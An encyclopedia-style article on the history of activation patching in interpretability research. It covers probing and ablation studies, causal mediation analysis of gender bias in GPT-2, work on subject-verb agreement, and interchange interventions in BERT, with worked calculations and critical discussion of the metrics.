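# The history of activation patching as a method in interpretability research

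## What activation patching is, and the ablation studies before it

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network are responsible for a given output. A researcher runs a trained model on one input, saves some of its intermediate values, and copies them into a second run on a different input. If this changes the second run's output, the copied values carried information that affects the output. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that explains a model's behaviour by how its components work. Researchers have applied activation patching mostly to language models.

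"Activation patching" is the general term for a method with several names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. Different groups introduced these names for similar experiments, and some now refer to only one variant.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models in patching studies are transformers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a transformer processes text as tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. GPT-style models are trained on a single task, predicting the next token in a sequence.

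The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Each head computes a weight for every token it can draw on, takes the weighted average of the tokens' vectors, and derives its output from that average. The heads in a layer work in parallel, each with its own parameters. The MLP processes each position separately. A neuron is a single entry in one of the model's internal vectors. Its value on a particular input is called its activation, and researchers also use "activation" for the value of a whole vector.

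*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a description of this architecture that suits patching well. Every token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each head and each MLP takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. Because the outputs are summed, an experimenter can replace one head's output and leave the rest of the sum unchanged. The later layers then compute from the altered sum.

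After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of these values over all tokens. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give a fuller technical introduction in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

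### Three runs

The standard procedure compares two prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains it using the example prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris". The researcher stores the activations of the components under study.
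2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome". The researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" once more, but at one chosen component the researcher overwrites the activation with the stored one from the clean run. Everything downstream of that component follows from the new value.

If the patched run's output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched-in activation was enough to cause that shift in this context.

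The results of patching depend heavily on how closely the prompts match. Zhang and Nanda call this way of building the second prompt symmetric token replacement. The researcher replaces the key tokens with the same number of similar ones, so every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. Both prompts here also have the same grammar and require the same kind of answer. A component that deals only with those shared features will have much the same activation in both runs, so copying it from one to the other will change little. Only the landmark differs, so a large effect points to components that carry information about the landmark.

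A single patch gives little information, so researchers repeat the third run for every component of interest, such as every attention head, and plot the effects as a map of the model. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for people outside the field, describes research practice as a sweep across layers, positions and prompt pairs. The informative results in such a map lie between two trivial extremes. Copying the whole residual stream at the landmark's tokens before the first layer amounts to swapping the prompt, and copying it at the last position after the last layer amounts to swapping the answer.

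Searching over smaller units takes more runs. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a search over whole layers needs a number of runs proportional to the number of layers, while a search over single neurons multiplies that number by the length of the activation vector. The paper considers whole layers easy to search but hard to interpret. Neurons and heads give a finer picture, but a large model may have too many of them to test one by one.

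### Measuring the effect

Zhang and Nanda describe three ways of putting a number on the change in output.

The simplest metric is the probability of the correct answer, here "Paris". The patching effect is this probability in the patched run minus its value in the corrupted run.

The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Paris" minus "Rome". Since softmax divides by the same total for both tokens, this difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It does not depend on the logits of any other tokens in the vocabulary.

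The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

D(clean ‖ run) = Σ P_clean(t) × ln( P_clean(t) / P_run(t) ), summed over all tokens t.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It can be computed without choosing a wrong answer for comparison. A successful patch reduces the divergence, so the patch's effect is the corrupted run's divergence minus the patched run's.

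Raw differences are hard to compare between prompts, because some prompts leave a wide gap between the clean and corrupted runs and others a narrow one. Zhang and Nanda therefore divide the change in logit difference by that gap:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The value is below 0 if the patch pushes the model further from the clean answer, and above 1 if it overshoots the clean result.

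Here is the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" are 15 and 11 in the clean run, 11.5 and 13.5 in the corrupted run, and 13 and 12 in the patched run. The logit differences are then 4, −2 and 1, and the normalised effect is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5. The patch restored half of the gap. If, to keep the sums short, these two words were the model's whole vocabulary, the other two measures would follow from the same logits:

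| Measure (all numbers invented) | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.24 | 0.88 |

The same patch restores half, seven tenths or nearly nine tenths of the effect, depending on the measure, because softmax compresses differences near 0 and 1 and stretches those in the middle. Zhang and Nanda's paper largely examines how choices such as the measure change published conclusions.

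### Reading information out of activations

In the years before patching, researchers often studied the inside of a language model by training a small, separate classifier, called a probing classifier or probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a model that labels a text's sentiment. The researcher takes activations from one of the model's layers and trains a probe to predict something else from them, such as each word's part of speech. If the probe does well on examples it has not seen, the activations contain information about parts of speech.

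However, the researcher trains the probe afterwards on stored activations, and it plays no role in the model's computation. Its accuracy measures what a classifier can extract from the activations, but doesn't show whether the later layers use that information. Belinkov remarks that early work largely assumed they did.

There are good reasons to doubt that a probe's accuracy shows that a model uses a property. Belinkov reviews a 2019 experiment in which Hewitt and Liang replaced a probe's labels with random ones. Some probes still scored well, which they could only do by memorising words. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training data in which a property had the same value in every example, so representing it would not help a model. Probes could still learn to predict the property.

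In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues deleted information from the activations of BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. For each of six grammatical properties, they trained a linear classifier on the activations and projected out the directions it relied on. They repeated these two steps until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the modified activations.

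A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing the most common label. Deleting that information barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting part of speech, in a coarse scheme of 12 classes, lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much deletion reduced word prediction accuracy, though six is a small sample. They also suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer than the one they altered.

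Deleting an equal number of random directions for each property served as a control, showing how much of the fall in accuracy came from losing information about that property. Deleting the directions for coarse part of speech reduced accuracy to 61.9%, while deleting as many random ones left it at 89.7%, so most of the fall came from losing the part-of-speech information. Deleting the 738 directions for syntactic dependencies (grammatical links between words) reduced accuracy to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%, so most of that fall would have happened whatever information the directions contained.

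### Ablation studies of 2018 and 2019

Other researchers intervened on components directly, without using a classifier. In an ablation, the experimenter removes a component's contribution and measures how much performance drops. Early studies mostly removed the contribution by setting the component's output to zero.

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, applied zero ablation to translation models built from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sentence one word at a time and carries an internal state forward. They trained 18 models on United Nations documents, three for each of five language pairs and three that copied English. They guessed that neurons matter if similar ones develop in independently trained models, so they ranked each of the 500 neurons in the top layer of a model's encoder (the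 part that processes the source sentence) by how strongly it correlated with some neuron in another model. To test the ranking, they ran the encoder as usual, set chosen neurons to zero, and let the rest of the model produce the translation. On an English–Spanish model, zeroing the top 50 neurons lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 to 3 points for the bottom 50.

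Both ablations remove the same number of neurons, so comparing the top-ranked neurons with the bottom-ranked ones serves as a control. The comparison shows that the ranking picks out neurons translation depends on, but not what those neurons do. To learn that, Bau and colleagues correlated activations with properties of the text. They found, for example, that a word's position in the sentence accounted for 92% of the variance in one highly ranked neuron. They also changed the values of individual neurons to alter the tense, number or gender of the translation, with varying success. Unlike the zeros used in ablation, these new values represented particular properties.

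In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off attention heads by multiplying their outputs by 0. One of their models was an English-to-French transformer with 96 self-attention heads in its encoder and a BLEU score of 36.05. Switching off one head at a time changed the score significantly in only 8 of the 96 cases, and in half of those the score went up. In most layers, a single head out of 16 was sufficient. The clear exception was the last encoder-decoder attention layer, which brings information from the source sentence into the translation. Reducing that layer to one head lowered the score by more than 13.5 points.

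A further experiment in the same paper showed that the heads the model could spare one at a time could not all be removed together, which rules out the conclusion that most heads do nothing. Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, starting with those that a sensitivity score marked as least important. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, and 40% in a version of BERT, before performance dropped sharply. They describe most heads as redundant "given the rest of the model". If two heads supply the same information, removing either one changes nothing, so a single ablation cannot distinguish such a pair from two idle heads.

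In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how an LSTM keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural. Their test sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "the boys near the car greet the guy", and the model passed if it gave "greet" a higher likelihood than "greets". They set each of the model's 1,300 units (neurons) to zero, one at a time.

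Two units stood out. Zeroing unit 776 seriously reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and zeroing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between the subject and the verb, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, about chance, without unit 776. On sentences with the reverse combination, it fell from 87.2% to 54.2% without unit 988.

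This result shows much more than that a unit is important, because the sentences came in matched versions that differed in the number of a noun. A drop in accuracy on only one version therefore had to concern number. On a more mixed set of sentences from ordinary text, ablating unit 776 still reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but ablating unit 988 had no comparable effect, so an experimenter with only that test set would have missed unit 988.

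Even here, ablation gave only part of the answer. No single ablation harmed performance on short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". Lakretz and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the rest of the network, without the two units, and could still decode the subject's number until a second noun came between the subject and the verb, so the information was also stored elsewhere. To find out how the two units worked, the researchers inspected the LSTM's internal gates and the weights from each unit to the verbs. They found that both units stored the subject's number and held it until the verb was due.

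### What to put in a component's place

Zero ablation doesn't show which information a component carried, because setting the component to zero removes all of it at once. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Zeroing it may make "is" less likely relative to "are" after a singular subject. The neuron would then seem to handle subject-verb agreement in general, although it responds to only one noun.

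The second question is whether the damage comes from the missing information or from the zero itself. Zero does not inherently mean "absent" inside a network. As Mueller and colleagues point out, a neuron's usual activation may be far from zero, in which case zeroing it gives the later layers an input unlike any they receive in normal use. Researchers call such a value off-distribution. Performance may then drop because the later layers process the unusual input poorly, regardless of what the component normally contributed.

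Suppose a neuron has the value 8 after a singular subject and 10 after a plural one. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is far outside its range. Mean ablation substitutes the average over many inputs, here 9. This removes the distinction between singular and plural but keeps the general level, though the neuron never has the value 9 on a real sentence. Resample ablation copies the value from another input picked at random. The result is always a value the neuron takes on real sentences, but sometimes an 8 replaces an 8 and nothing changes.

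In activation patching, unlike in resampling, the researcher usually chooses the other input deliberately. For example, a sentence that begins "The key" would naturally be paired with one that begins "The keys". If copying the neuron's value from the second sentence into the first shifts the prediction from "is" towards "are", the neuron carries information about grammatical number. The experiment shows the direction of the neuron's effect as well as its size.

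That precision also means patching can miss relevant components. Mueller and colleagues note that replacing activations with a constant such as zero detects any component that influences the output, relevant or not, while swapping activations between two prompts detects only components whose activations differ between them. In the landmark example, a head that detected the phrase "is in" and signaled to later layers that the answer must be a place could be indispensable in both runs and still show no patching effect. The choice of the second prompt therefore determines which components the experiment can find. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues turned that choice into a systematic procedure for language models, using causal mediation analysis, a framework from statistics.

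## Gender bias in GPT-2: causal mediation analysis, 2020

Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome. In the standard example, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin, which statisticians call the mediator.

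In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl considers a manufacturer that wants to remove the headache its drug causes and needs to know whether the drug would still work. To find out, it would have to give each patient the drug with the amount of aspirin that patient would have taken without it, rather than one fixed dose for everybody, because patients also take aspirin for other reasons. Pearl called the resulting change the natural direct effect. James Robins and Sander Greenland had defined it in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). The natural indirect effect is the change that results when patients do not get the drug but take as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

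*Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this scheme to language models. An edit to the prompt replaces the drug, the gender bias of the next word is the outcome, and a neuron or an attention head is the mediator. The input affects the output both through the mediator and through other routes in the model.

One reviewer objected in NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2020) that the analysis relies on unstated assumptions, such as the absence of hidden common causes. A longer article, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), explains why this is less of a problem for language models than in medicine. Researchers can run the same sentence through a model under any intervention and record each result, whereas statisticians need assumptions to estimate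 a drug's effect because they can't observe one patient both with and without it.

### Total, direct and indirect effect

Take the prompt "The nurse said that". A model with a gender bias gives "she" a higher probability than "he". Vig and colleagues measure the bias as a ratio:

y = P(anti-stereotypical word) / P(stereotypical word).

For a prompt about a nurse, the bias measure is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". A value below 1 means the model favors the stereotypical pronoun. The edit to the prompt replaces the profession with a word for the gender opposite to the stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman".

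Write y(sentence, z) for the ratio when the model reads a given sentence and the component under study has the value z. The component takes the value z_original on the original sentence and z_altered on the edited one. The three effects are then:

total effect = y(altered, z_altered) / y(original, z_original) − 1

direct effect = y(altered, z_original) / y(original, z_original) − 1

indirect effect = y(original, z_altered) / y(original, z_original) − 1

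Vig and colleagues average each of them over all the sentences in a dataset.

In the paper's worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", so y is 3.1/22.4, or about 0.1384. After "The man said that", it gives "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, so y is 31.5/2.4, or 13.125. The total effect is 13.125/0.1384 − 1, or about 93.8. The published figure is 92.6 because the paper rounds the two ratios to 13.1 and 0.14 before dividing.

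### The indirect effect is a patch

Measuring the indirect effect of one neuron takes four steps:

1. Run the model on "The man said that" and store the neuron's value at the word "man".
2. Run it on "The nurse said that" and record the ratio of "he" to "she".
3. Run it on "The nurse said that" again, but overwrite the neuron's value at "nurse" with the stored one.
4. Divide the new ratio by the one from step 2 and subtract 1.

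This is activation patching, but it copies values from the corrupted run into the clean one, the reverse of the Eiffel Tower example. If the patch raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21 (an invented figure), the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.5. Measuring the direct effect also involves a patch, in which the model reads "The man said that" while the neuron keeps its value from the nurse sentence.

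The word "natural" in Pearl's terms marks the difference from zero ablation. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) explain in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* that the neuron receives its value from another real input instead of a constant. Zero ablation is closer to prescribing the same dose of aspirin to every patient, since it sets the neuron to zero for every input.

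### Models and sentences

The main experiments used five sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from a distilled version with 82 million parameters to GPT-2 XL with 1,558 million. For the neuron experiments, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts.

The attention-head experiments used prompts adapted from two existing sets of sentences, Winobias and Winogender, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the farmer. The edit changes "she" to "he", and y compares the probabilities of the two continuations. The patch replaces a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the other words, not the head's output. The head then weights the words differently, but the vectors it averages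 still come from the original sentence.

Vig and colleagues dropped every example with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. In GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 Winobias examples and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. In the distilled model, the average rose from 0.012 to 0.118. The main results therefore describe only sentences on which the model shows the bias, which suits a search for components but overstates how strong the bias is overall.

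### Sparse effects

When Vig and colleagues patched one head at a time in GPT-2 small, a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, had much larger indirect effects than the rest. They then built up a set of heads, each time adding the one that most increased the joint effect. Ten heads matched the effect of patching all 144 together, and the first six added came from layers 4 and 5. A model with random weights showed no such concentration, so training must have produced it. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so patching all 144 cancels part of what the top ten contribute.

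Patching 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of those neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. This result is less striking than the one for heads, because patching the whole embedding at the profession word amounts to swapping the word, which must produce the total effect. The embedding has 768 neurons, nearly 8% of the 9,984 in the embedding and the 12 layers together, so the 4% is about half the size of a set that is guaranteed to work.

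Later work supports parts of these findings. Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, used the same definitions to study models after debiasing and fine-tuning, and found the largest differences in neurons of the first two layers. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) compared mediation analysis with two other methods for identifying components in GPT-2 small. The components found by the three methods overlapped significantly, and retraining only those components reduced gender bias with less damage to general language modelling than retraining the whole model. According to the paper, the results are sensitive to the choice of dataset.

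According to the longer article, the conference paper studied only one of the article's three findings, sparsity. The article adds analyses of how components combine and how the total effect divides, five more models, and other measures of bias. However, the conference paper had already noted that direct and indirect effects roughly add up to the total for the top ten heads.

### Do the components work together?

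To find out whether components reinforce one another, Vig and colleagues compared the sum of the indirect effects from separate patches with the effect of patching all the components at once. The difference was only 0.7% to 11.3% for attention heads, which suggests that heads act largely independently. It was much larger for neurons.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Total effect, Winobias | Total effect, professions (all neurons patched together) | Sum of separate neuron effects, professions |
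|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 82 | 0.12 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 0.25 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 0.77 | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 0.75 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 1.05 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

Patching all the neurons includes the embedding, so their joint effect equals the total effect by definition. Vig and colleagues conclude from the gap that neurons combine "synergistically".

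The measure could produce much of this gap, because changes in a ratio multiply. Suppose 100 neurons each raise the ratio by 5%, regardless of what the others do. Their separate effects are 0.05 each and sum to 5. Together they multiply the ratio by 1.05 a hundred times, which gives a joint effect of about 130. The same 100 contributions would add up if measured by the logit difference, which is logarithmic. A joint effect far above the sum could therefore occur even if the neurons do not interact.

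Small effects combine almost additively. For example, two heads that each raise the ratio by 10% would together raise it by 21%, close to the sum of 20%. The effects on Winobias are hundreds of times smaller than those on the professions, which may partly explain why heads looked independent and neurons did not.

### Direct plus indirect

In a linear model, the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Nothing guarantees this in a transformer, but Vig and colleagues found that it held approximately for the attention heads. With their definitions, the sum is exact if, for every sentence,

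y(altered, z_altered) − y(altered, z_original) = y(original, z_altered) − y(original, z_original).

For the direct and indirect effects to add up to the total effect, changing the component must shift the ratio by the same amount whichever sentence the model is given. Adding y(altered, z_original) − y(original, z_original) to both sides of this equality gives the total change on the left and the sum of the direct and indirect changes on the right. Dividing each change by y(original, z_original) gives the three effects.

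Vig and colleagues computed both sides of the condition, relative to the original ratio, for every head and every WinoBias example. A line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78. The equality holds well on average, with considerable scatter in individual cases.

When Vig and colleagues patched all the attention heads together, the indirect effect exceeded the direct effect in every GPT-2 model except the smallest, so in those models most of the bias on these sentences passes through attention weights. The direct effect combines all the remaining routes. They suggested measuring effects along specific paths next, which researchers later did with path patching.

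The findings carried over best to models that, like GPT-2, predict text from left to right. Transformer-XL and XLNet also had sparse head effects that roughly decomposed. Results were mixed for BERT and similar models, which fill in masked words. There is no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words with these models, and whether the indirect effects in one version of BERT looked sparse depended on the scoring scheme. None of the other five models fully shared GPT-2's pattern of neuron effects, which were very strong in the embeddings and dropped rapidly after them.

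### A ratio of ratios

Some sentences make any pronoun likely and others make all of them unlikely. Measuring bias by dividing one pronoun's probability by the other's removes this shared factor. Dividing again by the ratio on the original sentence adjusts for differences between templates. With "man" in the profession slot, the ratio of "he" to "she" ranged from 3.0 to 55.4 across the 17 templates, so raw differences would have given some templates far more weight than others.

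Small changes in the probabilities can greatly change the total effect, however, because it is calculated by dividing by small numbers. If the model had given "he" a probability of 0.31% instead of 3.1% after "The nurse said that", the total effect would be about 947 instead of 94. Recalculating it from the rounded probabilities printed in the conference paper (0.03, 0.22, 0.32 and 0.02) gives 116.

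The scale is also asymmetric. A patch that multiplies the ratio by ten has an effect of 9, and one that divides it by ten has an effect of −0.9. These equal and opposite changes average about 4 across two sentences, so a few sentences with large positive effects can dominate a mean.

On the professions dataset, the article reports an average total effect in GPT-2 small of 129.4 for stereotypically female professions and 15.2 for stereotypically male ones, and suggests that the female professions carry stronger stereotypes. These two labels may be reversed. The article's overall average is 112.3, which would require the group with the higher figure to supply over four fifths of the examples, but the article lists several times more male professions than female ones.

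Vig and colleagues repeated selected analyses with three other measures and report that their conclusions are robust. The general patterns persisted, with less absolute sparsity, but the effect sizes changed a good deal. On Winobias, the total effect in GPT-2 XL was 4.2 times that in GPT-2 small by the original measure. It was 2.6 times as large by the difference between the two normalised probabilities, and only 1.1 times as large by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The claim that larger models are more biased therefore holds on this dataset, but the size of the difference depends almost entirely on the measure.

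### The first extension: subject-verb agreement

The conference reviewers also questioned whether the method would work beyond a choice between two options, and whether results from simple templates would generalise. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to a new topic, subject-verb agreement, though this is again a choice between two options, a singular or plural verb. Their edit changes the number of the subject, so "author" becomes "authors", and y is the probability of the verb form that was wrong before the edit divided by the probability of the form that was right.

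The study used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures, adapted from templates by Lakretz and colleagues. In two structures, the verb directly follows its subject. In the other four, one or two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause comes between them. The study covered the five GPT-2 sizes, Transformer-XL and XLNet.

When the verb directly followed the subject, total effects ranged from 1,000 to 5,000. Values this large are easy to reach because the measure multiplies the model's preference for the right form on the singular sentence by its preference on the plural one, then subtracts 1. A model that favours the right form by 50 to 1 in both sentences has a total effect of 50 × 50 − 1 = 2,499.

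Finlayson and colleagues then patched neurons one at a time and averaged the indirect effects of the top 5% in each layer. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, when the verb directly followed the subject, the effects kept rising towards the last layers. When anything separated the two, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. They interpret these two patterns as a sign that the models use two mechanisms for agreement. XLNet showed the same pattern for all structures.

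Part of the contrast may come from the position of the patch. Vig and colleagues set neurons at the edited word. If the patch here is also at the edited word, the subject, then it falls on the last word of the prompt whenever the verb comes next. The model's prediction is computed from that position, so the patch can affect the output even in the final layer. When an adverb separates the subject from the verb, information about the subject must move to a later position before the final layer. Patching the subject after that point cannot change the prediction, so the fall to zero would follow from the architecture.

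Position is probably not the full explanation. Mueller, Xia and Linzen repeated the experiment in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish and found two patterns in each language. They included several BERT-type models, which predict the verb at a separate mask token, so the subject is never in the position that produces the answer.

Both studies also tested whether different sentence structures use the same neurons. In GPT-2 medium, Finlayson and colleagues found that grammatically similar structures generally shared more of their top neurons. As a control, Mueller, Xia and Linzen ran the same search on common word pairs such as "coaxial cable". Almost none of the top neurons for those pairs were also top neurons for agreement, so it is unlikely that the agreement neurons merely respond to familiar sequences.

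Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent results for attention heads, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still describes the sharing of heads between constructions as largely unexplored.

An indirect effect measures how much of an edit's influence passes through a component, not what the component computes. Two neurons with the same indirect effect could do different things in the same calculation. Atticus Geiger and colleagues addressed this problem with interchange interventions, which use swaps of this kind to test a specific hypothesis about the algorithm a model follows.

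## Natural language inference: interchange interventions, 2020 and 2021

Geiger, Richardson and Potts published *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* in 2020, the same year as the gender-bias study. They wrote down steps that a model might follow and tested whether one of its internal vectors functions as a variable in those steps.

In an interchange intervention, the researcher patches one internal vector from a source input into the model's run on a base input, and makes the corresponding swap in the hypothesized algorithm. If the hypothesis is right, the model's output should match the algorithm's.

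### A worked example with three digits

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result, and then adds z.

The researcher begins with the algorithm. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the stored sum is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), the stored sum is 9. Replacing the stored sum in the base calculation with 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12.

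Next comes the same swap in the network. Suppose the researcher suspects that a particular neuron holds x + y. They copy its value from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) and look at the answer:

| Network's output after the swap | What the neuron would be contributing |
|---|---|
| 12 | x + y, as the hypothesis requires |
| 9 | z |
| 15 | the total, x + y + z |
| 6 | nothing |

One match could be a coincidence, so the hypothesis requires a match for every ordered pair of inputs. With three digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. If all of them match, and the same holds for the neuron that should carry z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. A causal abstraction is a simpler description of the network in which changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons.

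A probe cannot replace this test. Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which one neuron holds x + y and another holds the total, and the output depends only on the total. A probe would recover x + y perfectly from the first neuron, but swapping that neuron's value would leave the answer at 6.

### Entailment and negation in BERT

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis. For the 2020 study, Geiger and colleagues built a dataset of 2,678 examples. The two sentences in each example differ by one noun, and one of the nouns is more general than the other. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". Without "not", the sentence about flowers entails the sentence about plants. The dataset has 1,202 examples with "not" and 1,476 without.

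A BERT model trained on a standard inference dataset scored 94.4% on the examples without negation and 2.2% on those with it, so it was evidently ignoring "not". After further training on negated examples, it scored 90.0% on negated sentences whose exchanged nouns had not appeared in that training. The researchers wanted to know whether it now followed this algorithm:

1. Find out which of the two nouns is more general, and store the relation.
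2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the relation.
3. Answer "entailment" if the resulting relation runs from specific to general, and "neutral" otherwise.

In the paper's illustration, the base input is a negated example with "trees" in the premise and "elms" in the hypothesis. The relation runs from general to specific, "not" reverses it, and the answer is "entailment". The source input has "pugs" in the premise and "dogs" in the hypothesis, so its relation runs from specific to general. If the researcher copies over the vector thought to hold this relation, the "not" in the base input should reverse it and change the answer to "neutral". If the answer stays the same, the model must store the relation somewhere else.

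BERT has 12 layers, and the study considered three positions in each: the two exchanged nouns and a marker at the start of the input. A probe could detect the relation at 34 of these 36 locations, which hardly narrowed the search. Testing every pair of examples at every location would have taken almost 300 million swaps, so Geiger and colleagues tested a random sample of pairs at each location and chose the most promising location, layer 3 at the hypothesis noun. They then ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples.

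The researchers measured success by looking for subsets of examples in which every swap between two members gave the algorithm's answer, rather than by averaging over all the swaps. Each subset had to contain both relations, because if all its examples shared one relation, the algorithm's answer would never change, and a vector that the model ignored would pass. Finding the largest such subset is computationally infeasible, so they used a heuristic search, which found four separate subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. Together these make up about 9% of the dataset.

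If each swap had randomised the output, the expected number of subsets larger than 20 would have been below 10⁻⁸, so the result is not luck. But ruling out random output is a weak test, because the two relations are equally common and even a vector with no influence would match the algorithm on half of all pairs. The stronger evidence is that the model's answer changed in many swaps where the algorithm required a change, and the paper reports many of these in each subset.

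The largest subset covers only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in the dataset. Geiger and colleagues take this as a sign that the subset reflects a coherent area of meaning, but it also limits the finding to a small part of the vocabulary. They conclude that BERT "at least partially" implements the algorithm. Larger subsets may exist, because the model could store the relation in different places for different inputs, and they tested only one location fully.

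### Sentences with several quantifiers

The 2021 paper gave the method a formal basis and applied it to a harder dataset, whose sentences combine quantifiers, negation and modifiers. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm can solve the task by comparing matching words, then the phrases that contain them, then the whole sentences. BERT scored 88.50% on the test set, and a bidirectional LSTM scored 46.32%.

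Geiger and colleagues tested one intermediate result at a time, such as the relation between the two object phrases ("bread" in "no bread"). They took 1,000 examples that the model answered correctly and ran the swap on all million ordered pairs at each candidate location. They called a pair successful if the network and the algorithm gave the same answer after the swap, and impactful if the swap changed the algorithm's answer. A location's score was the size of the largest set of examples in which every pair succeeded in both directions and at least one pair was impactful.

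For almost all the phrase-level results, BERT matched the algorithm on a significant number of examples, while the LSTM matched it on much smaller sets. The best location for the relation between the object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the premise's object phrase. Few other locations passed the test for this relation, although probes could detect it almost everywhere.

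Requiring only one impactful pair is lenient, because a large set could consist mostly of swaps that should change nothing. The paper also reports a stricter measure, the success rates for only the swaps that change the answer.

The training data also makes BERT's result less surprising. It included pairs of matching phrases labeled with the relation between them, so the models were trained on examples of the intermediate results they were later tested for. Without these examples, BERT's accuracy fell to 54.51%. Still, the LSTM was trained on the same data and showed little of the structure.

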